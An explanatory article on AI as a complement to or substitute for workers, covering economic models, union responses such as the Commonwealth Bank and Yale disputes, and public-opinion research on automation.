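# AI as a complement to workers or a substitute for them: effects on resistance and adoption

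## What it means for AI to complement or replace workers

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now draft documents, answer customers, write software and read medical scans, all of which employers otherwise pay people to do. An employer can present such a system to staff as a tool that will help them or as a machine that will do their work instead. Economists similarly call a technology a complement to labour if it raises the value of a worker's labour, and a substitute if it takes over work that a person would otherwise do for pay, and so lowers the demand for that person's labour. Outside economics, people mostly use the terms augmentation and automation.

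A frame is a description of AI that stresses either how it complements workers or how it replaces them. The question is whether the frame, or workers' own belief that the technology will take over their jobs, changes how hard they resist, how fast employers adopt the technology and who checks its work. The frame could well make no difference, because workers may pay less attention to what management calls a machine than to what happened the last time management bought one.

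The same AI tool can be described in very different ways, as a case from Australia shows. In July 2025 the country's largest bank, the Commonwealth Bank, announced that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs after installing an AI "voice bot" to handle customers' telephone queries. In a statement carried by Cyber Daily, a bank spokesman presented the bot as a help to staff, who could turn to complex queries that need "empathy and experience" once the simple ones were automated. The bank also insisted that the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week, according to Lee's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, which is a reason to employ fewer people. But staff told their union that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones to cope, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts,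 admits they got it wrong*.

The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank withdrew the cuts. In a statement quoted in Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*, the bank conceded that it had misjudged how many people it needed and that "the roles were not redundant". The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls. A bot can take 2,000 calls a week out of the queue, but staff will still be busier if the total number of calls rises by more than that.

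### Output, prices and the level of analysis

The economic definition is more exact than the everyday one. It depends on the marginal product of labour, which is the output a firm gains from one more hour of work. If using slightly more of a technology raises the marginal product of labour, the technology and labour are complements. If it lowers it, they are substitutes. In calculus terms, they are complements when the cross-derivative ∂²Y/∂L∂T is positive and substitutes when it is negative, where Y is output, L is labour and T is technology.

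A call centre might be able to answer 50 more calls a day if it hired an eleventh agent. If it also used a bot that looked up each customer's account in advance, the same agent might add 60 calls. If the bot instead handled most of the callers itself, the agent might add only 20. Total output can rise in both cases, so a productivity gain alone does not show whether a technology benefits the worker.

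Employers hire workers for the revenue their output brings in, so the price of that output also matters. If labour is the only cost and competition forces firms to pass on any saving in full, a tool that halves the labour needed for each unit of a product also halves its price. The price elasticity of demand determines how much sales then rise. It is roughly the percentage rise in sales for each one per cent cut in price. If that elasticity is a constant ε, halving the price multiplies sales by 2^ε. Each unit takes half the labour, so employment becomes 2^ε ÷ 2, or 2^(ε−1), times its old level.

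With a price elasticity of demand of 0.5, sales rise by 41% and employment falls by about 29%. With an elasticity of 1, employment doesn't change. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales nearly triple and employment rises by about 41%. The tool and the workers' skills are the same in all three cases, so whether the tool cuts or adds jobs depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls.

If a tool doubles what workers produce in an hour, its effect on jobs depends partly on what happens to prices. A firm that holds its price up and keeps the saving sells no more than before, so it needs half the labour however sensitive demand is to price. A small firm that gets the tool before its rivals barely moves the market price, so an hour of labour becomes about twice as valuable to it and it wants to hire. Once every competitor has the tool, the price falls and jobs may go. Workers at a firm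 that adopts early could therefore reasonably welcome a machine that will later shrink their occupation.

Marty Manley, a former union organiser and US assistant secretary of labor, gives examples of both kinds of demand in an essay for the policy group American Compass. As solar power got cheaper, sales grew so fast that the industry added thousands of jobs. People ate only a little more when food got cheaper, so the country needed fewer farmers. Manley adds that such effects are hard to predict, which makes it hard for anyone, including employers and unions, to describe a new technology truthfully when it arrives.

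Whether AI is a substitute depends on whether one means for a task, a job or an occupation. At the level of a task, the Commonwealth Bank's bot is a substitute because it answers a query that a person would have answered. A job is a bundle of tasks, and a support agent who no longer resets passwords may become more valuable at the remaining ones, or may have only enough work left to fill half a week. Employment in an occupation grows or shrinks with demand.

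Technology first complemented bank tellers and later replaced many of them. Cash machines took over much of their cash handling and reduced the number each branch needed, but banks opened more branches, and the number of US tellers doubled from about 300,000 in 1970 to around 600,000 in 2010, according to the American Compass essay. Then mobile banking made branches less necessary, and by 2024 about 347,400 full-time teller jobs were left, though this figure excludes part-timers and so may overstate the drop. Similarly, the internet at first helped travel agents find destinations, then let customers book for themselves, after which 70% of travel agent jobs disappeared over two decades.

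Across the workforce, exposure to AI has so far been a poor guide to job loss. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) compares a measure of how applicable AI is to each US occupation, built from records of how people use Microsoft's Copilot assistant, with employment and wages from 2019 to 2024. Occupations with high scores gained jobs and pay over the period. A well-known 2017 forecast was a somewhat better guide. Occupations it had rated at high or moderate risk of computerisation had weaker employment than low-risk ones, though their wages rose too. The paper compares trends without trying to isolate AI's effect, and ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, more than halfway through the period, so the results reveal little about the more capable systems that followed.

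### Five kinds of technological change, and a dispute

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) sorts technologies into five categories, rather than just complements and substitutes, based on how they affect expertise, the specific know-how that a task requires. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson argue that expertise commands high pay when the work needs it and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent traffic collisions, but almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard within days, while learning to be a controller takes years. In the United States, crossing guards earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000. They call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do.

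| Kind of technology | Example | Effect on the value of expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: workers do their existing tasks better | An electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | Up or down, since higher output can lower its price | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting: machines do their existing tasks better | A lighter, faster electric stripper | Up or down, for the same reason | Ambiguous |
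| Automating: machines take over workers' tasks | A robot that installs cable | Down; old expertise becomes obsolete | No |
| Expertise-levelling: less expert workers can do what only experts did | A pulse oximeter, which reads blood oxygen without a laboratory | Up for newcomers, possibly down for incumbents | Ambiguous |
| New task-creating: people have work that did not exist | Ethernet and fibre-optic cabling | Up; the work needs new expertise | Yes |

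"Labour-augmenting" is rated only "ambiguous", although augmentation sounds favourable in everyday speech. As in the elasticity example, an electrician who strips cable twice as fast is more productive, but if the price of the work falls far enough, electricians as a group can still earn less.

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that firms can choose among these kinds, and illustrate this with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics, an occupation with 161,000 workers in the United States and median pay of $79,000. The first uses cameras and sensors to direct an untrained worker's hands step by step, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can service an aircraft. The second takes diagnostic data and photographs from a trained mechanic, recommends tests, completes the paperwork and helps novices learn faster. The third trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a field with almost no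 existing workers to undercut. An airline could use either of the first two to pursue cheap and reliable maintenance, but they would leave its mechanics in very different positions. Acemoglu and colleagues think the choice tends to go the wrong way because leading firms see more profit in automating expertise and because AI researchers' highest goal is to build machines that outdo people at everything.

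The economists also think AI is better suited to collaboration than to full automation. A tool that works alone has to be right nearly always, whereas a tool that advises an expert, such as a stethoscope, can be useful even with many errors. This argument is persuasive for error-prone systems but weakens as they become more reliable. The economists' working examples also leave the main question open. An assistant built by the electrical company Schneider Electric reportedly halved the average time its engineers spend on a maintenance report. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the assistant to raise demand for engineers and electricians, but acknowledge that no data exist to test its effect on wages.

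Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) had already argued, in *The Turing Transformation*, that technologies cannot be sorted this way, because automating one person's task can open up opportunities for another. They model a job made of two tasks, with a product that needs both in equal amounts. Only specialists do the first task well, while anyone can do the second. Without AI, firms hire specialists to do the whole job, because splitting it between two people wastes effort on coordination. Once an AI can do the first task, firms can hire anyone.

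Suppose two newcomers are available for every specialist. Splitting the job reduces output by 40%, and paying for the AI takes 20% of what is left. A specialist doing both tasks used to produce 1 unit a day. With the AI doing the first task, the specialist and two newcomers each spend the whole day on the second and together produce 2.88 units after paying for the AI, or 0.96 each. If competition for workers turns all of that into wages, the newcomers, who might have made 0.4 elsewhere, more than double their income, while the specialist, who could have earned as much as 1, earns slightly less. If specialists are the only workers, nobody gains, and total pay per specialist falls from as much as 1 to 0.96. In the model, specialists can lose pay even to an AI that no firm buys, because firms can threaten to buy it, which weakens the specialists' bargaining position.

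London's taxi drivers are the best-known real example. They used to study for three or four years to memorise the city's streets, and a phone now gives that knowledge to everyone. Agrawal and colleagues emphasise the newcomers. About 200,000 people drove taxis and limousines professionally in the United States in 2018, and more than ten times as many now drive for Uber. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that entrants vastly outnumber the drivers they undercut, but they decline to call ride-hailing pro-worker because it made the existing drivers' expertise common and lowered their pay. The two groups disagree mainly about whose gains count, rather than about the facts.

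In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, Gans responds directly to the five-way classification. Gans argues that its definition requires a technology both to spread capabilities among workers and to make those capabilities more valuable, even though expertise is valuable largely because it is scarce. Teaching everyone to read eliminated the premium for literacy, yet nobody calls schooling anti-worker. Gans adds that a tool's effects are too hard to predict for anyone to promote the right tools, and that economists should start by identifying what the market fails to price. The schooling comparison is strong when considering workers as a whole, but weaker when considering resistance. The mechanics, taxi drivers and call-centre agents who already hold the jobs can organise against a change, while the people who would gain are mostly elsewhere and often don't yet know they would benefit.

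### What workers want automated

Workers' own preferences do not line up neatly with these categories. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025 and used their answers to build a database called WORKBank. It covers 844 computer-based tasks that AI agents (software that carries out multi-step work on its own) might take over. Workers rated only tasks they had done themselves. They first considered how much they enjoyed each task and how worried they would be about losing their job if an AI could do it. Then they said how much they would want an AI to do it for them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely).

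The average answer was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks. Few tasks drew strong feeling either way, with about 7% averaging 4 or more and 6% averaging 2 or less. For 69% of answers of 3 or higher, workers gave freeing up time for higher-value work as a reason, and for 47% they said the task was repetitive or tedious. Workers were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) and tasks whose automation made them fear for their job (−0.22). In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3. One worker in that field wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious but specified "No content creation."

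These answers look like a weak guide to what a firm could automate without resistance, because people who do the same task disagree widely about it. Once Shao and colleagues allowed for differences in pay, experience, attitudes to AI and other personal traits, the task itself accounted for only about 5% of the remaining variation in the answers. The wording may also have made automation more appealing, since an AI that does a task "for you" implies that you keep your job.

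In the same study, 52 AI specialists judged what agents could already do. For roughly 43% of tasks, workers wanted automation and the specialists thought it feasible. About another 32% fell into the study's "red light" zone, where AI could do the task but workers did not want it to. Workers also rated how much human involvement each task needs, on a five-step scale from none to continuous. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI, and on nearly half of all tasks they wanted more human involvement than the specialists considered necessary. Agents have become far more capable since early 2025, so the red-light zone has probably grown unless workers' preferences have also changed.

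When participants described aloud how they pictured using AI at work, 28% expressed some fear or dislike. Of those, 45% distrusted the technology's accuracy or reliability and 23% feared that it would replace them, so a manager's promise that nobody will lose a job would address only the less common of these two concerns.

### From frame to belief to resistance

Arguments about AI at work often fail to distinguish four things that can vary separately. A tool's design is what it does, as when the Commonwealth Bank's bot answers simple calls without a person. The frame is what the employer says about the tool. The worker's belief is what the worker expects to happen. If the worker expects to lose work to the tool, that belief is called perceived substitution, whether or not it proves correct. Displacement is the jobs, hours or tasks that measurably disappear afterwards.

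In the bank's case, the tool was presented largely as help for workers. The union's national secretary called the affair an attempt "to dress up job cuts as innovation". The decision displaced fewer workers than announced, because the 45 affected were eventually allowed to stay, move elsewhere in the bank or take the redundancy payment. A tool designed to assist workers can still lead to job cuts, and an employer who sincerely calls a tool a complement can be proved wrong ten years later, as happened to anyone who told travel agents that a tool would complement their work.

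A US survey cited by Acemoglu and colleagues found that 52% of workers worried about AI's effect on their jobs. Among those who already used AI at work, 42% expected it to reduce their opportunities, compared with 30% of those who did not. This suggests that familiarity with AI may not reduce workers' fear of it, although people who use AI may work in occupations more exposed to it.

Jobs displaced by AI are hard to count. The Finance Sector Union estimates that more than 10,000 Australian banking jobs disappeared in two years, and The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) attributes many of them to offshoring or AI, without separating the two. According to the same report, the Commonwealth Bank is expected to have cut 1,000 jobs by the end of 2026. Call-centre staff who doubted the bank in 2025 could cite that figure, although nobody has shown how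 many of those cuts are due to AI.

If describing AI as a complement or a substitute matters, it presumably does so by changing what workers believe, and therefore how much they resist. Resistance then slows deployment or changes its terms, including the terms of human oversight, which means a named person's duty and power to check, override or refuse what an AI system produces. Any of these steps can fail. Workers may disbelieve the description, as the bank's staff did, or believe that their jobs will go and do nothing because they see no way to stop it.

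Workers' resistance can be quiet or organised. One organised form is collective bargaining, in which a union negotiates pay and conditions with an employer on behalf of all the workers it represents, and the two sides sign a binding contract. Another is a strike, a joint refusal to work that is meant to cost the employer more than giving way would. A third is a grievance, a formal complaint that the employer has broken the contract. Whether workers have good reason to use any of these against a labour-saving machine depends a good deal on how they and the employer would divide the gains.

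Most US workers have none of these tools. Unions represent fewer than 6% of private-sector workers, according to the American Compass essay, and the law lets a union bargain with at most one company at a time. Workers can still resist in ways that strike statistics would not record, such as ignoring the AI, withholding knowledge, or working slowly. Manley recalls a shop steward, the union's representative on the factory floor, advising an eager young machine operator to "Stretch things out. Make the work last."

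The causal chain is also hard to test because expected resistance can influence how employers describe AI. An employer who expects trouble from a strong union has good reason to call the system a complement to workers, so that description may coincide with strong resistance even if it reduces resistance somewhat. The description may also affect oversight without changing how workers react, since a manager who buys a system as a replacement for staff may see no reason to keep anyone on to check it. Experiments that assign the description at random can remove the first difficulty, but they ask about situations in which nobody's own job is at stake.

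## When workers have reason to resist a labour-saving machine

If fear of replacement is to end in a strike or a bargaining demand, four things have to be true:

1. Workers believe that the machine will take over their jobs.
2. They expect to lose more from it than they gain.
3. They can act together.
4. They have leverage, which is the cost they can impose on the employer by refusing to work.

A manager who calls the machine a complement may change what workers believe and expect, but the description does not affect their union or the cost of a strike.

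Workers can be wrong to expect a machine to take their jobs, as bank tellers would have been if they had feared the cash machine in 1970, but their fear can still lead to a strike. Even workers who are right need not end up worse off, because their employer could pay them enough to make up for the loss.

### A bargain that both sides should accept

Imagine a firm with 100 workers who each earn $80,000 a year. A machine would do the work of 30 of them and cost $0.6 million a year to run. The firm would save $2.4 million a year in wages, for a net gain of $1.8 million. The 30 workers would find other jobs at $50,000, so each would lose $30,000 a year, or $0.9 million in total.

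The firm gains twice what the workers lose, so any yearly payment between $0.9 million and $1.8 million would leave both sides better off. At the midpoint, $1.35 million, the firm would keep $0.45 million and each displaced worker would receive $45,000 a year on top of the new salary. Workers offered that total of $95,000 should want the machine.

The bargain becomes impossible only if the average displaced worker loses more than $60,000 a year. If pay were the only loss, that would mean the worker could find no job paying above $20,000, which could happen to older workers in a town with one large employer. Some people also value a job for the skill, standing and colleagues that come with it. Someone who takes a $30,000 pay cut and would need another $35,000 a year to make up for the rest loses $65,000 in all, which is more than the firm could afford to pay.

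Otherwise, something besides replacement has to explain the workers' resistance. Perhaps the firm offers the workers no compensation. If it can install the machine without their agreement, it doesn't need to pay them to agree, and the 30 workers together lose $0.9 million a year.

Or the workers may not trust the offer. Once the machine is running and the 30 have left, they have no work to withhold, and the firm could stop paying. A lump sum would protect them, but at 5% interest, $1.35 million a year for ten years is worth about $10.4 million today, nearly six times the firm's annual gain from the machine. Paying that much in advance would also expose the firm to the risk that the machine performs worse than expected, or that the remaining 70 workers demand a large raise once the firm depends on it.

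The two sides may also fight over how to divide the gain. A union usually doesn't know how much a machine is worth to the employer. If it guesses $3 million a year, it may hold out for $2 million when the machine is actually worth less than that to the firm. A strike may follow, even though both sides would accept the machine on the right terms. To an outsider, that strike looks much like one meant to keep the machine out.

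American musicians received a share of the gains from a technology that replaced them. After recorded music reduced live work, record companies agreed to pay into trust funds that hire musicians for free public performances. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1971) included the funds in a survey of how unions and employers had adjusted to new technology. The money went to musicians as a group, so a player who lost work to recordings had no special claim to it.

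### When a union gains from labour-saving technology

Dowrick and Spencer's *Union Attitudes to Labor-Saving Innovation* (1994) models when a union that cares only about its members' wages and jobs has good reason to oppose a labour-saving machine. In the model, the union first decides whether it favours the technology, then bargains with the firm over wages. The firm then decides how much to produce and how many people to employ. Wage bargaining comes after the union's decision on the technology because, Dowrick and Spencer argue, the two sides often cannot credibly commit in advance to wages under the new process.

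The technology makes each worker as productive as θ workers used to be. If the firm employs L people at wage w, it has θL units of effective labour, and each costs w/θ. When θ rises, effective labour gets cheaper and the firm wants more of it, but it needs fewer people to supply each unit. The net effect depends on η, the wage elasticity of labour demand, which is roughly the percentage rise in the labour a firm wants for each one per cent cut in its cost. With wages fixed, the change in employment is:

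dL/dθ = (L/θ)(η − 1)

A technology that makes workers 10% more efficient cuts employment by about 5% if η is 0.5 and raises it by about 5% if η is 1.5. A single firm can have a high η because lower costs let it take customers from its rivals. An industry as a whole has fewer rivals to take customers from. In a review that Dowrick and Spencer cite, six of eight industry-level estimates of η were below 0.5.

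A union that bargains over wages may win a raise that makes up for lost jobs. To see when, Dowrick and Spencer use a simplified industry in which n firms sell the same product and demand follows a straight line. The union's welfare is (w − v)^γ × L, where v is what members could earn elsewhere and γ is the weight on pay relative to jobs. When γ is 1, the union maximises the total extra income that its members earn by having these jobs. The lower γ is, the more it cares about the number of jobs. A 1% rise in efficiency then changes the union's welfare by approximately this percentage:

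(γ − 1) + (γ + 1) × Z × c/(a − c)

Here a is the price at which nobody would buy the product, and c is the labour cost of one unit if workers earned only v. Z is 1 for a union that covers the whole industry, when every firm gets the technology. Z is n for a union at a single firm, when only that firm gets the technology and its rivals have no unions.

Suppose there are four firms, a is $100, c is $20 and γ is 0.5. For the industry-wide union, the result is −0.5 + 1.5 × 0.25, or −0.125, so the technology leaves it slightly worse off. For the union at a single firm, the result is −0.5 + 1.5 × 4 × 0.25, or +1. Members of both unions have the same preferences and face the same machine, but the single-firm union gains because its firm takes business and jobs from the other three. If γ were 1, the industry-wide union would gain too.

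Dowrick and Spencer conclude that opposition is most likely from industry-wide or craft unions in industries with little competition, and least likely from single-firm unions in competitive industries. They find that a union's attitude depends on how much its members fear losing jobs, and has no systematic link to its bargaining strength. Lommerud, Meland and Straume (2006), in *Globalisation and union opposition to technological change*, likewise find that unions have a rational incentive to oppose labour-saving technology when labour demand is inelastic and they care much more about employment than about wages.

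If that is right, unemployment insurance and retraining should reduce opposition even if the machine and managers' description of it stay the same. Dowrick and Spencer suggest that either firm-by-firm bargaining in competitive markets, as in the United States, or national bargaining with generous insurance, as in Sweden, could also reduce it. They contrast both systems with the industry-wide and craft unions of Britain before Margaret Thatcher took office in 1979. Strong opposition was uncommon in Britain by 1984, when 6% of union representatives in a survey of 775 plants reportedly resisted technical change strongly and 27% slightly, while the rest favoured it.

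Dowrick and Spencer acknowledge that their model leaves out the pace of work, working conditions and autonomy. The union in the model also correctly foresees the machine's effects, so describing the machine differently would not change the union's position. Calling AI a complement or a substitute can influence only people who are less sure how it will affect them, as most workers presumably are.

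### Who can act together

Unions have more choices than to accept a machine or fight it. Sumner Slichter, James Healy and Robert Livernash, three Harvard labour specialists, identified five policies in *The Impact of Collective Bargaining on Management* (1960), a large study of American industry:

- **Willing acceptance**, which they considered the most usual policy.
- **Opposition**, or trying to keep the technology out.
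- **Competition**, or keeping the old method alive by making it cheaper, for example by accepting lower pay.
- **Encouragement**, or pressing a backward employer to modernise so that it survives.
- **Adjustment**, or letting the machine in while trying to control who runs it, what they earn and how fast jobs disappear.

They thought the choice depended on the type of union, the economic health of the industry or occupation, the nature of the change and the stage it had reached. A craft union, which organises people who do one kind of work, has more to fear than an industrial union, which organises everyone in a plant. A union in a growing industry can accept machines that would ruin a union in a shrinking one. Opposition tends to give way to adjustment once a machine has clearly succeeded.

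Parker (2022), in *Adapt or Resist?*, explains why the type of union should matter so much. If all 100 workers in the imaginary firm belong to one union, 70 of its members have safe jobs. A month-long strike would cost each of those 70 about $6,700 in pay to protect someone else's job, and they may expect raises if the machine makes the firm more profitable. If the threatened 30 have their own union, every member's job is at risk. The leaders' interests also differ. If leaders of the mixed union accept the machine, they lose mainly the members who would have voted against them for doing so, while leaders of the smaller union may have no union left.

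Parker's opening examples fit this account. Rotterdam's dockworkers, whose union covered few occupations, shut the port for 24 hours in January 2016 and later accepted automation in exchange for job guarantees into 2020. In 2018 the Las Vegas Culinary Workers Union, which represents bartenders, housekeepers, porters and kitchen staff, had authority to strike over a contract in which automation was an issue. It settled for retraining and advance notice. Parker tests the theory more closely on two American cases from 1950 to 1975. Two cases are enough to trace how the mechanism might work, but too few to rule out other differences between the unions as the explanation.

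This is compatible with Dowrick and Spencer, who expect an industry-wide union to be more hostile than a single-firm one. They consider a union that spans competing firms, so one firm's gain comes partly at the expense of members at other firms, whereas Parker considers one that spans occupations, so the people who gain from a machine vote alongside those who lose. Both effects would apply to a union that covers many occupations at many firms.

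Even united workers need leverage, and AI can reduce it. According to New Labor Forum, when graduate workers at Boston University went on strike, a dean suggested that professors could use tools like ChatGPT to give feedback or run discussions of readings. The union objected that software could not replace the work of teaching and mentoring. But if software can do even part of that work, a strike harms the university less. Workers who expect a tool to weaken future strikes have reason to resist it before it arrives, even if none expects to lose a job. Automation can also increase workers' leverage, since a few technicians who keep an automated plant running may have more of it than the many people they replaced.

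### Cheap talk and binding promises

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it, isn't bound by it, and can't easily be checked. Suppose that half the employers who buy an AI tool intend to keep their staff and half intend to cut them. Both kinds want staff to stay calm, so both call the tool a complement. A worker who hears this still has no way to tell which kind of employer they have, so they should still put the chance of cuts at 50%.

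Suppose the union asks for a contract clause that forbids layoffs. An employer who intends to keep everyone loses little by signing, while the firm with the $1.8 million machine could lose most of its gain. If only the first kind of employer signs, workers can infer from the signature that their jobs are safe, which they could not infer from the speech. A refusal is harder to interpret, because an employer may sincerely see the tool as a complement today and have no idea what it will do in three years. Unenforceable reassurance can still be somewhat credible when the employer will need the same workers' cooperation again, because breaking its word would damage its reputation.

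An employer may also refuse to make any binding commitment. In its *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Harvard rejected a union's proposed contract language and kept the right to use AI "in its sole discretion". The union may raise concerns in a committee.

Yale University has made some binding promises, but they cover layoffs much better than they cover the gradual job losses its clerical union now fears. Yale committed $150 million over five years to AI in August 2024 and soon launched Clarity, a platform that gives staff access to several chatbots. In October 2026 the union, Local 34-UNITE HERE, published *Artificial University*, a report that predicts a slow loss of clerical jobs through "passive automation", in which nobody is fired but the employer uses AI to cover the work of people who quit or retire instead of hiring replacements.

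The report relies heavily on workers' own accounts. Tamera Sternberger, who works in Yale's fundraising office, used to spend weeks drafting and revising appeals to donors. Managers now produce nearly all of that writing with AI, and Sternberger organises events and moves equipment. Another worker, Dana Greene, was encouraged to ask Clarity about travel rules before asking a manager, which makes it unclear who would be responsible for an expensive mistake.

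Yale says that using AI is "voluntary", according to *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs* (Deminne, 2026). The union disputes this, pointing to mandatory training sessions and job advertisements that ask for AI skills. Even if staff are free not to use AI, that doesn't settle whether Yale will refill their posts when they leave.

The evidence that AI has already eliminated jobs at Yale is weak. Union membership peaked at 4,112 in April 2025, as Deminne reports, and the union now reports 3,933 members, a drop of about 4%. Yale also paused hiring in the summer of 2025 ahead of a higher federal tax on its endowment. Yale University and Locals 34 and 35's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2022) offered staff aged 60 or over with at least 25 years' service $1,500 per year of service if they retired in April or May 2026. Both the pause and the offer would shrink the union even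 if AI had replaced no one. In the union's March 2025 survey, 719 of 2,455 respondents said AI or automation was in use in their department, but this doesn't measure how much work was lost. The union also published its report during contract negotiations, when it had a strong incentive to stress the threat.

The union's complaint about the contract is stronger. When a new technology may displace staff or substantially change their jobs, the 2022 agreement commits Yale only to "endeavor" to give 90 days' notice. Yale must negotiate over the effects if the union asks, but it may go ahead with the technology if the two sides disagree. An arbitrator can then rule on the effects and the remedy, but not on the decision. The union says it never received notice of the AI rollout and has filed a grievance. It calls the lack of notice a breach of a legal duty, though the word "endeavor" may make that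 hard to prove.

The agreement offers much more to people whose posts Yale eliminates, including 90 days' notice of layoff, help finding another post and a pool of temporary work. These protections don't apply to posts that are already empty. Even an attrition guarantee, a promise that jobs will disappear only as their holders retire or leave, would permit what the clerical workers describe. The agreement refers to a duty to replace departing facilities workers one for one, which the university and the facilities workers' union, Local 35, were already arguing about in 2022. It lists no such duty for clerical staff.

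Passive automation can therefore eliminate jobs without displacing current staff. But the remaining staff may inherit their former colleagues' work, and their union loses members and strength. At a rally in October 2026, one union member described doing work that three people used to do.

### Four explanations for the same resistance

Replacement is only one possible reason for the anger at Yale. If workers mainly fear losing their jobs, they should object only to technologies that save labour. *Union Effects on Product and Technological Innovation* (2021) offers some support for this. It argues that unions prefer new products to labour-saving processes, and finds in British and Norwegian workplace data that local bargaining leads to more product innovation, sometimes alongside new technology.

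Workers may instead resist losing control of their work or losing the skilled part of it. The union for technology staff at the New York Times filed a grievance over management's use of AI to monitor their work, Fox News reported. The union argued that the monitoring broke the contract and gave a distorted picture of what members do; the newspaper disputed the grievance's account. Such a dispute can arise without any job losses. Sternberger, too, still has a job but has lost the writing that made up at least half of it. Representatives of a union at Rutgers University write in Academe Blog's *Meeting the Moment* (2026) that its members are "not fearful of technology" and understand well how it does and doesn't work for their labour.

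A third possibility is that resistance mostly depends on workers' bargaining power. Workers who can stop a port or a newspaper may fight over small changes because they expect to win, while workers who are far more threatened but have no union do nothing. This is compatible with Dowrick and Spencer's finding that a union's strength does not determine its attitude, because a union can dislike a machine and still lack the means to oppose it.

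Finally, workers may object to the terms on which a machine is introduced rather than to the machine itself. Peitchinis (1983) argues in *The Attitudes of Trade Unions Towards Technological Changes* that the growth of strong unions reduced workers' antagonism to new technology, partly because membership protected them. A meta-analysis, *Unions, innovation, and technology adoption*, found that unions reduced investment in innovation in every country considered, but that the effect had weakened over time and appeared larger where labour markets were more flexible. This pattern is consistent with workers resisting more when they have less protection. However, firms may also invest less because they expect unions to claim the returns later, even if workers do not resist.

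The explanations differ most clearly in what should happen after an employer makes a binding promise of no layoffs:

| Explanation | Where resistance should be strongest | After a binding promise of no layoffs | After the employer calls the tool a complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Where workers expect to lose their jobs | Mostly ends | Falls if workers believe it |
| Loss of control or skill | Where the tool monitors people or takes over skilled tasks | Largely continues | Changes little |
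| Leverage | Where a strike would cost the employer most | Continues while workers can still win more | Does not change |
| Terms offered | Where the employer offers little or workers distrust the offer | Falls by as much as workers value the promise | Does not change without a better offer |

The Yale dispute could fit any row of the table. Speakers at a September 2025 rally asked for job security, child care and raises that matched inflation, according to the Yale Daily News article *Thousands rally for higher pay in Yale unions’ contract negotiations* (2025). More than a year later, the unions were still pressing for protections against AI (Glesby, 2026, *Yale labor unions push for AI protections*). A settlement that both raised pay and restricted AI would end the dispute without showing which mattered more to the workers.

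## How the two descriptions change what workers and the public say

Nearly everyone agrees when researchers ask whether AI should help people do a job, but whether they think AI should do the job instead depends on the job and on how good the AI is.

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 US adults about AI that replaces workers and AI that assists them for a 2025 working paper, *Performance or Principle*. Each participant rated about ten occupations from a list of 940. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, participants rated each occupation twice, first with today's AI in mind and then imagining an AI that did the job better than a person for less money. The public supported automating about 30% of the occupations with current AI and 58% with the better, cheaper version. Support for AI that assists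 a human worker rose from 94% to nearly 96%.

The two pairs of figures are hard to compare because SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) gives the 94% and 96% as shares of respondents, whereas the 30% and 58% are shares of occupations. The preference for assistance is strong, but subtracting 30 from 94 does not measure how strong.

Friis and Riley distinguish two reasons for opposing AI in a job. A performance objection is that the AI is too inaccurate, unreliable, slow or expensive, and this objection should fade as the technology improves. An objection of principle is that using AI for the job is wrong however well it performs. To detect objections of principle, they measured how morally repugnant people found AI in each occupation, on a scale from 1 to 7. Market Design's *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reprints scores ranging from 2.17 for file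 clerks to 5.86 for childcare workers and 5.91 for clergy.

About 12% of occupations stayed off limits on moral grounds. Since support for automation nearly doubled once people imagined an AI that was better and cheaper than humans, Friis and Riley conclude that resistance is about performance for most occupations. That may be too strong, because 42% of occupations lacked public support even with such an AI. If that group includes the morally protected 12%, as it seems to, then neither moral objections nor performance explains well why the other 30% or so lacked support. People were ambivalent about automating some jobs, including baker and nuclear reactor operator. Some participants may not have believed the imagined AI could perform as described, particularly when operating a reactor.

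Practical objections can also hide moral ones. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes research by de Mello and colleagues on people who give practical reasons for opposing AI but whose opposition does not depend on its consequences. A rise in this moral opposition of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread) predicted a 42% drop in actual use of AI, as much as 573 days later. This is a correlation, but it suggests that some workers would avoid a tool even if they were sure it would only help them. Both sets of findings could be right, because the public as a whole can come to accept AI in an occupation while a committed minority refuses to use it.

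Another US study, *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), asked 587 people about 100 uses of AI. Five qualities explained over 90% of the differences in how acceptable people found each use: risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability. Job loss is not one of the five, though people may count it as a risk. Calling a tool an assistant might reassure people about accountability as well as jobs, since the word implies that a person is still in charge.

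Public attitudes matter to workers who need outside support in a dispute, and the public favours some workers over others. The occupations the public wants to protect from AI tend to pay better and employ disproportionate numbers of White and female workers. The public would probably have less sympathy for Yale's clerical workers than for its chaplains.

### Why a gap between two questions is not a framing effect

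A framing effect is a change in people's answers when the description changes but the technology and its consequences stay the same. People who approve of AI assistance but reject automation may be responding to different consequences rather than different wording, because the question about automation describes somebody losing a job.

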